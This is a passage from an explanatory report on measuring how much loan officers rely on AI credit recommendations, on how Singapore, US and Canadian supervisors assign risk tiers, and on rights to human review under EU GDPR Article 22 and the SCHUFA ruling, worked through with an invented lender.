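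Langer and colleagues contrast such experiments with checklists, which an auditor might use to confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists. Checklists take little effort, but a human review that doesn't work can still pass one. Experiments require expertise, their results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. For a lender, a planted-error test is probably one of the easier experiments to run, because its officers already process files with a recorded outcome.

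### Hiding or changing the recommendation

Planted errors show whether officers catch mistakes. To measure how much the output influences their decisions, a lender has to vary what they see.

One way to measure reliance is to have officers decide before they see the recommendation and again afterwards. The AP suggests the first step, comparing assessors' own decisions with the algorithm's output, to check whether they have room for judgment. Researchers use the term "switch fraction" for the share of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice. That share is low whenever people already agree with the system, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases where the person first disagreed. It also separates correct from incorrect advice.

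Suppose officers decide 200 test files with known answers and initially disagree with the system on 50. After seeing the recommendation, they change 35 decisions to match it. The switch fraction is only 17.5% (35 ÷ 200), even though they switched in 70% of the disagreements (35 ÷ 50).

| When the officer first disagreed | Files | Officer gave way | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System was right | 30 | 24 | 80% |
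| System was wrong | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The second row is the worrying one, because in 11 files the officer had the right answer and gave it up.

For amounts, such as a credit limit, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called "weight of advice", which is how far people shift towards the system's figure. An officer who first sets a limit of €10,000, sees a recommendation of €6,000 and settles on €7,000 has moved €3,000 of the possible €4,000, a weight of 0.75.

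Asking officers to decide before they see the output may change the behaviour that the lender wants to measure. An officer who has committed to an answer may defend it, and will at least have read the file. The test can therefore understate reliance in ordinary work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Using a comparison group that doesn't see the output avoids this problem, but more officers have to spend time on the same files. If six of ten officers approve a file without seeing any output, but only two of ten approve it when they see "reject", the output has removed four of the six potential disagreements, or about 67%. *Beyond AI advice* estimates this for each case and then averages across cases.

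In the most direct test, the lender prepares two copies of each file that differ only in the AI's recommendation, randomly assigns them to different officers, and compares the final decisions. Suppose the decisions differ in 130 of 200 pairs, or 65%. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between officers, so the lender also needs pairs in which both copies carry the same recommendation. If 10% of those differ, the AI's recommendation probably accounts for about 55 of the 65 percentage points.

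This test comes closest to the definition of reliance, since it measures whether a different output would have produced a different decision. It could show whether the officer who signed 2,000 refusals, all in line with the score, relied on that score. However, it covers only the part of the process that the lender varies. If both copies contain the misread income of €2,400, the test can't show how much the officers depend on the payslip reader. To measure that, the lender has to change the extracted income and leave the payslip image unchanged.

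### Too many overrides, or too few

US bank supervisors were already examining overrides of credit scores in the 1990s, and their main concern was that lenders overrode too often. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, set out its approach in Bulletin 1997-24. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) listed "excessive overrides" among the bad practices that examiners had found and told banks to set maximum rates. It defined two:

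- The high-side override rate is the number of applicants rejected with scores above the cut-off, divided by all applicants above it.
- The low-side override rate is the number approved with scores below the cut-off, divided by all applicants below it.

The choice of cut-off can greatly change the override rate. Some banks refer everyone within a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and leave the whole band out of their override statistics. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted them to use the band's upper limit as the cut-off. Suppose the invented lender's 3,000 referrals are exactly the applicants in such a band. Leaving them out gives an override rate of zero. On the OCC's method, the low-side rate is 23%, because officers approved 1,158 of the 5,000 applicants who scored below the upper limit (the 18 plus 1,140 whom the system had recommended for approval). Neither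 rate measures how often officers overturn a recommended rejection, which is 1%, so anyone comparing lenders needs the numerator and denominator behind each rate.

The bulletin also sorted overrides by reason. Policy overrides follow a special rule for certain applications, informational overrides use facts that the model lacks, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". These categories are still useful for interpreting the 18 overrides. If 15 of them cite income that the document reader missed, the lender has found a fault in the document reader. An auditor who wants those reasons should sample overrides deliberately, because a random tenth of the 3,000 files would contain fewer than two of the 18 on average.

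Banks also had to track how overridden loans performed. This tests only the overrides that approved a loan, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. It is also slow, because borrowers' creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months after the loan to become apparent, according to the OCC. Even then, 18 loans are too few to prove much.

Loan officers can also discriminate through overrides. OCC examiners compared rejected applicants from legally protected groups with other applicants who had similar scores but got loans through overrides. A lender that reports only a single overall override rate could miss officers who make exceptions mainly for people like themselves.

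The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, says in *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of its credit-card examination manual, that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score. According to OCC (2011), high override rates, or overrides that consistently improve results, are often a sign that the model needs revision. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline reports a rumour that examiners looked more closely once overrides passed 10%, but adds that the examination procedures contain no such rule.

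Some central banks outside the United States have written override tracking into their rulebooks. The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) requires banks to identify overrides of model ratings and track their performance separately. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) expects the risk function to review business lines' overrides before they take effect, and the board to receive reports on them. These approval steps limit favouritism, but they also make accepting the output the easiest choice.

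Data-protection authorities have the opposite worry, that reviewers defer too much to the system, partly because the EU's highest court asks whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Data Protection Report describes ICO proposals from 2019 under which monitoring reports would flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output. The invented lender's 1% figure could therefore reassure a credit examiner but trouble a privacy regulator. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors would help the lender answer both.

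In April 2026 the OCC withdrew the 1997 bulletin and the 2011 guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the replacement, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the text, calls for controls that match a model's risk and materiality but does not mention overrides, so US banks no longer have an OCC formula for the override rate. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which seems to leave out a simple rule such as "reject above a 40% debt ratio". The guidance is not itself enforceable, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk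 management. Banks can still calculate the old rates, and the 1997 definitions are clear enough to keep using.

### Why rely less on a model that is usually right?

A lender with a good model may object to measuring reliance at all. If the model makes fewer mistakes than the officers, those who defer to it will make better decisions than those who follow their instincts, so high reliance is sensible. The FDIC's manual likewise says that well-designed models are usually more reliable than subjective methods.

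High override rates do not prove that review is good. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese small-business lender where the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved, yet the officers' changes reduced profit slightly on average. The 61% is a share of approved loans, so it cannot be compared with the invented lender's 1%. A lender that pressed its officers to disagree with the AI more often could lower its measured reliance and make its decisions worse.

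The objection is right about how officers should treat a good model, but it does not make the reliance figure irrelevant. Reliance measures how much of the model's error would reach applicants, and therefore how much control the lender needs. It does not measure how often the model is wrong. For recommended rejections, the two combine in a simple way:

wrong refusals = recommended rejections × share that are wrong × share of errors that officers miss

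Suppose 1% of the 1,800 recommended rejections are wrong and officers catch none of them. The lender wrongly refuses 18 people a month, and more human review might not be worth its cost. Then a data supplier changes the format of a field, and the share of wrong recommendations rises to 10%. The lender now wrongly refuses 180 people a month, although its reliance has not changed. The system's earlier accuracy did not protect against this change, but officers who catch 85% of errors would have kept the number to 27.

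The Federal Reserve's guidance also distinguishes the importance of a model's output to a bank's decisions from the model's inherent risk. It warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

A lender that relies heavily on a model does not necessarily need more officers. The EDPS checklist warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use, so adding reviewers is a poor way to fix a bad model. If the model is accurate and the lender relies on it heavily, an automatic alarm for unusual changes in the input data could catch the supplier's new format on the first day, before any officer had seen enough odd refusals to become suspicious.

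## Assigning a risk tier under supervisors' schemes

A lender that has graded a system's autonomy and measured its own reliance on it must still decide how strictly to control the system. Supervisors encourage lenders to match controls to risk, and lenders usually do so by assigning each system to a risk tier, which sets how strong its controls must be. A lender might require independent testing and human review of every refusal for systems in its top tier, but only an entry in a register for those in its bottom tier.

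Supervisors in Singapore, the United States and Canada have published criteria for assigning risk tiers. All consider autonomy in some form and leave much of the judgment to the lender. They disagree about whether a complicated model is riskier than a simple one. They also leave unclear how much human involvement should lower a system's rating. A lender can therefore rate a system as low-risk because people review its decisions, even if those reviewers catch very few errors.

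### Singapore's three dimensions

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published draft guidelines on AI for all financial institutions. It asked them to assess the "risk materiality" of each use of AI, roughly how much harm the use could do, on at least three dimensions. Hogan Lovells summarises them:

- Impact is what failure or malfunction could do to the institution, its customers and others.
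- Complexity depends on the technology, how the institution applies it and what data it uses.
- Reliance depends on how much autonomy the institution grants the AI and how much human oversight the process has.

A lender could score the two parts of reliance separately and still have to decide which one counts for more.

According to Baker McKenzie's client note *Singapore*, the draft also asked firms to rate each use's "inherent" risk before controls and its "residual" risk after them. Suppose misread payslips would make the invented lender wrongly refuse 60 people a month, and an automatic comparison with bank statements catches 45 of those errors. The inherent rating reflects all 60, and the residual rating reflects the remaining 15. The lender also needs the higher figure because it would wrongly refuse that many people if someone switched the comparison off.

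Under the draft, a firm would use the ratings to decide how much testing to do, and would prepare contingency plans for high-risk uses. When deciding how explainable a system must be, it might consider how far the final decision relies on AI and how much the result affects customers. A firm that had not integrated AI into its business processes would need only basic policies.

When MAS reviewed how a group of banks managed AI risk in 2024, it found banks already using the draft's three dimensions (impact, complexity and reliance) to rate their systems, and counting human involvement as something that reduces risk. The draft built on that review, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) explains, and extended the expectations to every kind of financial institution.

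The clearest objection was to using complexity as a primary dimension. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, told MAS that most of its members did not want this. It argued that a simple model can be high-risk if it materially affects clients, while a complex internal tool can be low-risk. It also objected to classifying all AI agents as inherently complex. If every agent gets the top complexity score, the score cannot distinguish an agent that reminds applicants about a missing payslip from one that refuses them credit. ASIFMA wanted to base the tier on impact and reliance, and to use technical characteristics and novelty only to adjust it.

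Complexity is still arguably worth counting because it affects how long an error lasts and which tests would find it. Staff can read a fixed rule and see why it refused someone, but they may not notice a fault in a language model until it has misread hundreds of documents. Complexity has much less effect on how badly a single refusal hurts an applicant.

While MAS considered the replies, the industry published an AI risk management toolkit. The MAS announcement of 20 March 2026, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), credits it to a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital-market firms and other partners. Its main part is a handbook with 17 recommendations, called "considerations". One of them, listed in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, is to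 assess the risk of each use case, apply proportionate controls, and review the system before and after deployment.

Four days later, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a second handbook, on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* covers both publications. The banks' handbook includes a case study on extracting data from documents, the lowest function on the ladder of autonomy, so banks evidently think even this function needs guardrails.

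MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and the clearest change from the draft is the timetable. The draft proposed a single 12-month transition period, and ASIFMA asked MAS to consider a longer or phased one. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, the 2027 date covers oversight and risk-management systems, and the 2028 date covers life-cycle controls and the firm's own capabilities.

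This order could require a Singapore lender to rate its rejection engine a year before it has to meet the expectations on human oversight. That will happen if the final guidelines keep the draft's grouping, which placed the risk assessment among the risk-management systems and human oversight among the life-cycle controls. During that year, the lender's residual ratings should credit only controls that already work, not those it plans to have by 2028.

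Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the MAS guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, but that firms can tailor their approach to their risk profiles. ASIFMA had wanted MAS to limit the rules on outside suppliers to AI that a firm procures itself. Managing the risks of third-party AI is now one of the four key expectations, so a lender that buys its credit score from a vendor should rate that score's risk as carefully as it would for a score it built. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

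Hogan Lovells described the draft and the toolkit as non-binding, but expected MAS to look at AI governance more often in routine inspections. Lenders should check the wording of the three dimensions in the final guidelines before they base a scoring sheet on the draft.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for the examiners who inspect US national banks. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites an executive order from October 2026. The term can include software that reads payslips, since it does not require a machine to outthink people.

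The OCC tells examiners that a bank may classify risk by the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight. Transfer of agency appears to mean how far the bank has handed the power to act from people to software, which is similar to autonomy. The OCC does not want technical sophistication to drive the rating. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

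The OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for outages when failure or misuse would have more serious consequences. The framework explicitly covers credit decisions, among other activities. It ends with an illustrative method for assigning tiers, which examiners can use to aid their judgment.

The framework binds no bank. The OCC wrote it for examiners, and phrases its main principle in terms of what banks "could" or "may" do. It tells examiners not to treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk, and says that banks need not define a separate appetite for it. Instead, examiners should ask how AI changes the credit, compliance and operational risks that a bank already manages. A bank can still expect questions based on the framework, and an examiner who finds a weakly controlled rejection engine can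 raise it under those existing categories. (The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it, so the framework is itself the product of a human in the loop.)

US banks also have the model-risk guidance of April 2026, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. That guidance does not cover generative or agentic models. The November framework largely fills this gap, and the OCC describes it as "more applicable" to such models.

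A single refusal can fall under both documents. Suppose the invented lender is a US bank whose document reader is a language model and whose credit score comes from decision trees. The November framework fits the document reader better, and the April guidance fits the score better. The lender's 40% debt-ratio rule seems to fall outside the April guidance, but the OCC's example of a rules-based agent suggests that examiners could consider the rule under the November framework if it can act on its own. A bank that gives each document to a different team could end up rating the reader and the score but not the refusal. It can avoid this by rating the whole chain once and recording which document applies to each part.

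### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, takes a third approach. It treats AI as one kind of model instead of writing separate guidelines for it. Under its Guideline E-23 on model risk, published in final form in September 2025 and effective 1 May 2027, OSFI expects institutions to give each model a risk rating, which determines how closely they manage it.

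OSFI lists autonomy among the qualitative factors in that rating, along with others such as a model's complexity, its business purpose, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. Institutions also consider quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio that the model covers. If the invented lender's applications rose from 10,000 to 50,000 a month, the portfolio factor would push up its rejection engine's rating even if nobody changed the software or its permissions. A higher rating makes sense because the same error rate would harm five times as many people.

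E-23 keeps complexity as a factor in assigning risk tiers, while the OCC plays it down. Unlike MAS's draft, E-23 has no separate dimension for reliance. Its definition of a model includes methods based on judgment as well as statistical ones. A debt-ratio rule that experienced underwriters wrote may therefore count as a model in Canada but fall outside the April guidance in the United States.

### Rating three functions side by side

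The practical effect of these differences is easiest to see with three functions of the invented lender:

- For extraction, a language model reads the payslips in all 10,000 monthly applications, and nobody checks most of the fields.
- For recommendation, a tree-based model suggests a result for the 3,000 referred applications, and an officer signs each decision.
- For automatic rejection, a fixed rule refuses 2,000 applicants whose debt ratio is above 40%, and no officer sees their files.

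Suppose the lender scores each criterion from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and adds the scores. For the OCC's third criterion, less oversight gets a higher score. The scale is invented and separate from the OCC's illustrative tiers, and a grader could defend slightly different scores.

| Function | Singapore draft: impact + complexity + reliance | OCC: consequences + transfer of agency + lack of oversight |
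|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 |
| Recommendation, if officers check every file | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Recommendation, if officers miss most errors | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 |
| Automatic rejection | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

Extraction gets 2 for impact because only some misread digits move an applicant across a limit. It gets 3 for reliance because every later step uses the extracted income. Under the OCC's criteria, it gets 1 for transfer of agency because the extraction tool can fill in a field but cannot decline an applicant.

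Under the Singapore criteria, the payslip reader ranks as riskier than the rule that refuses 2,000 people a month, but under the OCC's criteria the rule ranks as much riskier. The rule gets only one point for complexity in the Singapore total, which has no separate score for the power to act.

The hypothetical lender chose to add the scores, and the result is a good reason to use another method. The lender could start with the lower of the impact and reliance scores, because serious harm requires both a harmful error and nobody to stop it. It could then add a point for high complexity but subtract nothing for low complexity. Automatic rejection would score 3, and so would extraction (2 for impact, plus 1 for complexity). This method is close to what ASIFMA asked for. Trade associations usually want lighter duties, but this proposal would prevent a rejection rule from being placed in a lower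 tier just because it is simple.

The lender also has to decide what it is rating. According to Baker McKenzie, MAS's draft did not count a tool as AI if its outputs came solely from predefined rules. Rated alone, the 40% rule would therefore fall outside the Singapore assessment, although it has the highest total on the OCC's criteria. But the draft's definition of an AI system allowed for both models and "other machine-based components", so the rule is part of such a system when it uses an income figure extracted by a language model. ASIFMA complained that MAS used "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably. This example supports the complaint, because the result depends on which one the lender rates.

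Most of the disagreement disappears if the lender rates the whole chain, as it did for autonomy. The chain combines the reader's complexity with the refusal's impact and power to act, so extraction and automatic rejection both score 9 under both sets of criteria. The total for recommendation still varies by two points in each scheme, depending on how well the officers check.

### How light can the lowest tier be?

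Rating chains puts some modest tools in high tiers, and firms reasonably object. ASIFMA warned that MAS's draft could impose full AI governance on low-impact internal tools, and that keeping a detailed register of every use would discourage firms from adopting new uses. Documenting a tool that sorts internal emails also takes staff time away from testing the engine that rejects credit applications. A lender with hundreds of AI uses therefore needs a tier that requires very little work.

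ASIFMA's examples of minimal risk include "extractive tasks", which fits badly with its own principle that risk depends on use, reliance and the consequences of failure. A tool that copies names into a mailing list and one that copies incomes into a debt ratio both extract data, but only the second tool's errors can lead to a refused loan. The lender should therefore reserve the lowest tier for tools whose errors cannot affect a credit decision, whatever technology they use.

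ASIFMA also proposed letting firms move AI from a small pilot into use before they finish evaluating and testing it. That may be acceptable for the mailing list, but a small pilot of the payslip reader can easily miss a serious fault. If the reader badly misreads one payslip in 200, a pilot with 200 payslips has a 37% chance of containing no such error (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In full operation, the reader would then badly misread about 50 payslips a month.

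For a lender that finds the higher tier too costly, claiming a lower residual rating is better than seeking an exemption. The lender can automatically compare extracted incomes with bank statements, measure how many errors the comparison catches, and use that evidence to support the lower rating. The inherent rating stays the same, so the lender knows it must maintain the comparison.

### Can a reviewer lower the tier that requires review?

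Both MAS's reliance dimension and the OCC's third criterion let human oversight reduce a system's rating. This is circular, because the lower tier can then justify removing the reviewer whose presence lowered it.

Suppose the invented lender uses the rule that starts from the lower of impact and reliance. Its policy requires an officer to review every recommended rejection in tier 3, but only a monthly sample in tier 1. The recommendation function has an impact score of 3 and, because an officer signs every file, a reliance score of 1, so it falls in tier 1. A manager who wants to save money cites the tier and lets the 1,800 recommended rejections go out automatically, apart from the sample. This raises the reliance score to 3 and moves the function to tier 3, where the policy requires the officer review that the manager has just removed.

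The lender will discover this only when it next rates the function. If it rates once a year and the manager acts the day after a rating, up to 21,600 applicants (1,800 × 12) could be refused with almost no human review before the next rating.

Neither supervisor recommends this reasoning, but the criteria allow it. The OCC suggests more direct oversight for uses with higher consequences. That would keep the officers in place, because a wrong refusal is no less harmful without them. But a bank that classifies by all three criteria can let its existing oversight offset high consequences when it assigns a tier.

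MAS's draft called for lenders to rate risk before accounting for controls. This inherent rating determines which controls the lender needs, and the residual rating shows whether the risk that remains after them is acceptable. The approach works only if the lender excludes human review from the inherent rating. The draft made that difficult because it counted human oversight as part of reliance, which lenders assess for the inherent rating, and also listed it among the life-cycle controls. A careless lender could count the same officers twice, to lower both the inherent and the residual rating.

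One could object that it makes no sense to rate a tool that only advises as if no people were involved. A model that drafts credit memos has no effect until somebody reads them. If the grader assumes that the bank acts on every memo without reading it, the model looks as dangerous as one that lends automatically, and nearly every tool in a credit department ends up in the top tier.

The lender can meet this objection by separating what the software is permitted to do from how carefully officers check applications. An engine that technically cannot send a refusal can receive a lower score for transfer of agency even before controls are considered, because this limit is part of the system. The inherent rating should assume that no officer opens the payslip. On the OCC's criteria, a tool that only recommends then scores 7 and one that rejects automatically scores 9, and the difference comes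 from the software's permissions.

The residual rating should reflect how well the officers' review performs in tests. A team that catches 85% of planted errors justifies a residual rating much lower than the inherent one, but a team that catches 20% does not. The lower rating is also a reason to keep the first team, since the risk would return to its inherent level without it. According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, MAS's draft similarly expected human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, the decline in people's judgment after many decisions in a row.

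Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that risk tiers, autonomy levels and models of human oversight are increasingly insufficient on their own for systems built on foundation models and agents. They propose tracking how decision authority, process autonomy and accountability shift between people and AI over time. At the invented lender, such tracking would have shown decision authority moving from officers to software on the day the manager changed the setting. The lender would still need a threshold for how much movement is too much, which is most of what a tier provides. The two approaches work better together, because tracking can then show when the lender has crossed the limit set by the tier.

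The wording of a criterion can also make the circular argument harder to make. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drafted sound practices for AI in finance that list the "feasibility of human oversight" and the level of reliance on outputs among the factors in a risk assessment. Feasibility depends on factors such as how fast the system acts and whether a person could understand its output in time, so adding or removing officers does not by itself change how feasible oversight is.

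In a reply to the FSB, Shankar S points out that none of the twelve practices defines when an institution's reliance on a consequential AI decision becomes defensible, meaning that the institution can show, rather than merely assert, that its governance worked at the time. A planted-error test provides part of that evidence. But an applicant who disputes a refusal wants to know what happened to their own file, which a team's average of 85% doesn't show. The lender would also need a record of which documents the officer opened, what they checked, and whether they could have changed the result.

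## Checking for a right to human review in EU and UK law

An applicant who disputes a refusal may have a legal right to make the lender review it. In the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom, that right can depend on how the lender handled the applicant's own file, so a lender can't determine whether it applies from a risk tier or a policy document. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's new consumer-credit rules have a lower threshold, and UK law now depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

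### Working through Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes the right. A lender therefore needs a lawful exception before it starts making such decisions.

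The invented lender, which rejects 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications automatically, should first identify which of its steps are decisions. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court reads it broadly enough to cover any act that significantly affects someone. A refusal is therefore a decision, even when it follows from an income figure extracted from a payslip. The extraction itself probably isn't, because it doesn't evaluate anyone.

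The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. The 2,000 automatic rejections clearly do. Officers sign another 1,842 refusals a month, and 60 of those are plainly human decisions, because the officer went against a recommended approval. The other 1,782, in which the officer agreed with the system, may or may not count as solely automated.

Article 22 covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Automatic refusals of credit clearly qualify, since the GDPR's explanatory text gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automatic approvals arguably count too, because they lead to a binding contract. Few of the 5,000 applicants the lender approves automatically will complain, but some may have wanted a higher limit or a lower interest rate.

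If all these conditions hold, the lender needs an exception:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The applicant has given explicit consent.

Consent is hard to rely on, because the applicant has to give it freely, and someone who can't get a loan without agreeing has little choice. The contract exception seems to suit a lender better, but "necessary" is a strict test. The invented lender could argue that its staff can decide only 333 of the 10,000 monthly applications without the system. However, they would need to review only the 2,000 automatic rejections. This would take 167 hours a month, about one full-time job, at the officers' current pace of five minutes a file, or 1,500 hours, nine to ten jobs, at the 45 minutes a fully manual decision takes. If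 one employee could do the reviews, automatic refusal looks more like a convenience than a necessity. The lender has a stronger argument if it would need nine or ten, so its case depends on how thorough a review has to be.

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent to make automated decisions must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell them that the decision is automated, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must also provide for human intervention.

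To base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnic origin or trade-union membership, a lender also needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law. A lender whose model reads bank statements can use such data unintentionally, because the transactions may include payments to a clinic or a union.

### The SCHUFA case

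In the CJEU's case, a lender refused a loan to the applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores consumers. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group have.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

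The CJEU saw a gap in legal protection if, as SCHUFA argued, a score is only preparation for a decision that somebody else takes. SCHUFA's position has some common sense behind it, because its software cannot refuse anyone a loan. Under it, though, OQ could not have found out how her score came about. People can demand the logic of an automated decision only from the company that makes it. SCHUFA would not have been that company, and the bank, even if its refusal was automated, would generally not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

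On 7 December 2023 the Court closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It reasoned in three steps:

1. "Decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced that result by profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate a person.
3. The result affected OQ significantly, because according to the Wiesbaden court a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

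Scoring by a credit agency falls under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no person takes part, and not to the bank's refusal. A bank officer's involvement therefore matters only in determining whether the bank draws strongly on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment the same way, saying that even if people took part at the banks, they followed the score for almost all credit decisions. SCHUFA's software had very little autonomy, and the outcome depended on how far lenders relied on it.

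A credit agency that makes automated decisions needs an exception of its own. The contract exception fits poorly because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not the agency. The Wiesbaden court thought that only Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could authorise the scoring, but it had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Paragraph 31 is a valid legal basis. If it isn't, SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition. The CJEU also said that national law may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and consumers.

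Michalsons, a law firm, describes the case as ongoing after its return to Wiesbaden. In February 2024 the German cabinet proposed replacing Paragraph 31 with a new provision on scoring, Paragraph 37a, but the parliamentary term ended before the bill passed. An agency or lender that relies on German law for its exception should check later rulings in Wiesbaden and the current text of the Act.

### How strong is "strongly"?

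The judgment contains no percentage. The Court's only guidance is the phrase "in almost all cases" and the requirement that the score play a "determining role" in the granting of credit. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave, so it did not have to examine borderline evidence. Mondaq asks what a "determining role" means in practice and which features could identify one. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by Boardman and Lölfing of the law firm Bird & Bird, paraphrases it as relying "heavily", which is no more precise.

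Suppose the invented lender's recommendations repeated a credit agency's score. Its officers confirm 1,782 of 1,800 recommended rejections, or 99%, so it would be hard to argue that this falls short of "almost all cases". A bank that refused 60% of applicants with low scores, after looking at their income and savings, could argue this much more easily. It is unclear whether a refusal rate of 85% would count as "almost all cases".

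The Court looked at what happens to people with low scores, so a lender should calculate its rate of agreement with the score for those applicants alone. A bank might refuse everyone with a low score and also turn down half of its high-scoring applicants for other reasons. Its overall rate would look modest, but the score would still determine the outcome for the applicants who most need protection.

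Even a very high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because a careful officer might have turned the same people down for a recent insolvency. Giving officers files that differ only in the score would produce better evidence.

The same credit score can therefore be an automated decision when one bank uses it and mere information when another does, and the credit agency controls neither bank. The agency could ask its customers how they use its scores, or limit that use in their contracts, but it would have to rely on what they tell it. One could object that it makes little sense to place a legal duty on a party that can't see whether the duty applies. The Court would presumably reply that only the agency can explain the score.

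It is less clear how far the ruling covers scores that a lender calculates itself. The Court's answer concerns an agency that sends a score to a third party. Its argument about the gap in protection is weaker when one company holds both the model and the application, because the applicant can ask that company about both. The broad meaning of "decision" would still apply, but it is simpler to ask whether the lender's officer had a meaningful part in the refusal.

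### What an explanation has to contain

SCHUFA had refused to disclose its factors and weights, and the CJEU returned to that problem in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-assessment company (C-203/22). Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports that an Austrian telephone operator refused a customer a contract based on Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of how the decision was made.

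The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming trade secrecy. It must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

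Telling applicants what would have changed the result can expose an error that a standard letter hides, provided the letter includes the figure the system used as well as the rule. The applicant whose monthly income of €4,200 the payslip reader recorded as €2,400 has nothing to check if the letter states only that "your debt payments are too high in relation to your income". The applicant could see the mistake at once if the letter stated that the lender used an income of €2,400 and that the application would have met the limit at €2,625.

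### The Consumer Credit Directive requires only that processing is "involved"

Under Article 22, applicants can't know whether they have a right to human intervention unless they know whether the officer who signed their refusal really examined it. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, largely avoids this problem. Its paragraph 8 grants the right "where the creditworthiness assessment involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The paragraph doesn't use the word "solely" or set a test of how much a person contributed. The European Parliament's summary of the directive likewise ties the right to any assessment that "involves" automated processing.

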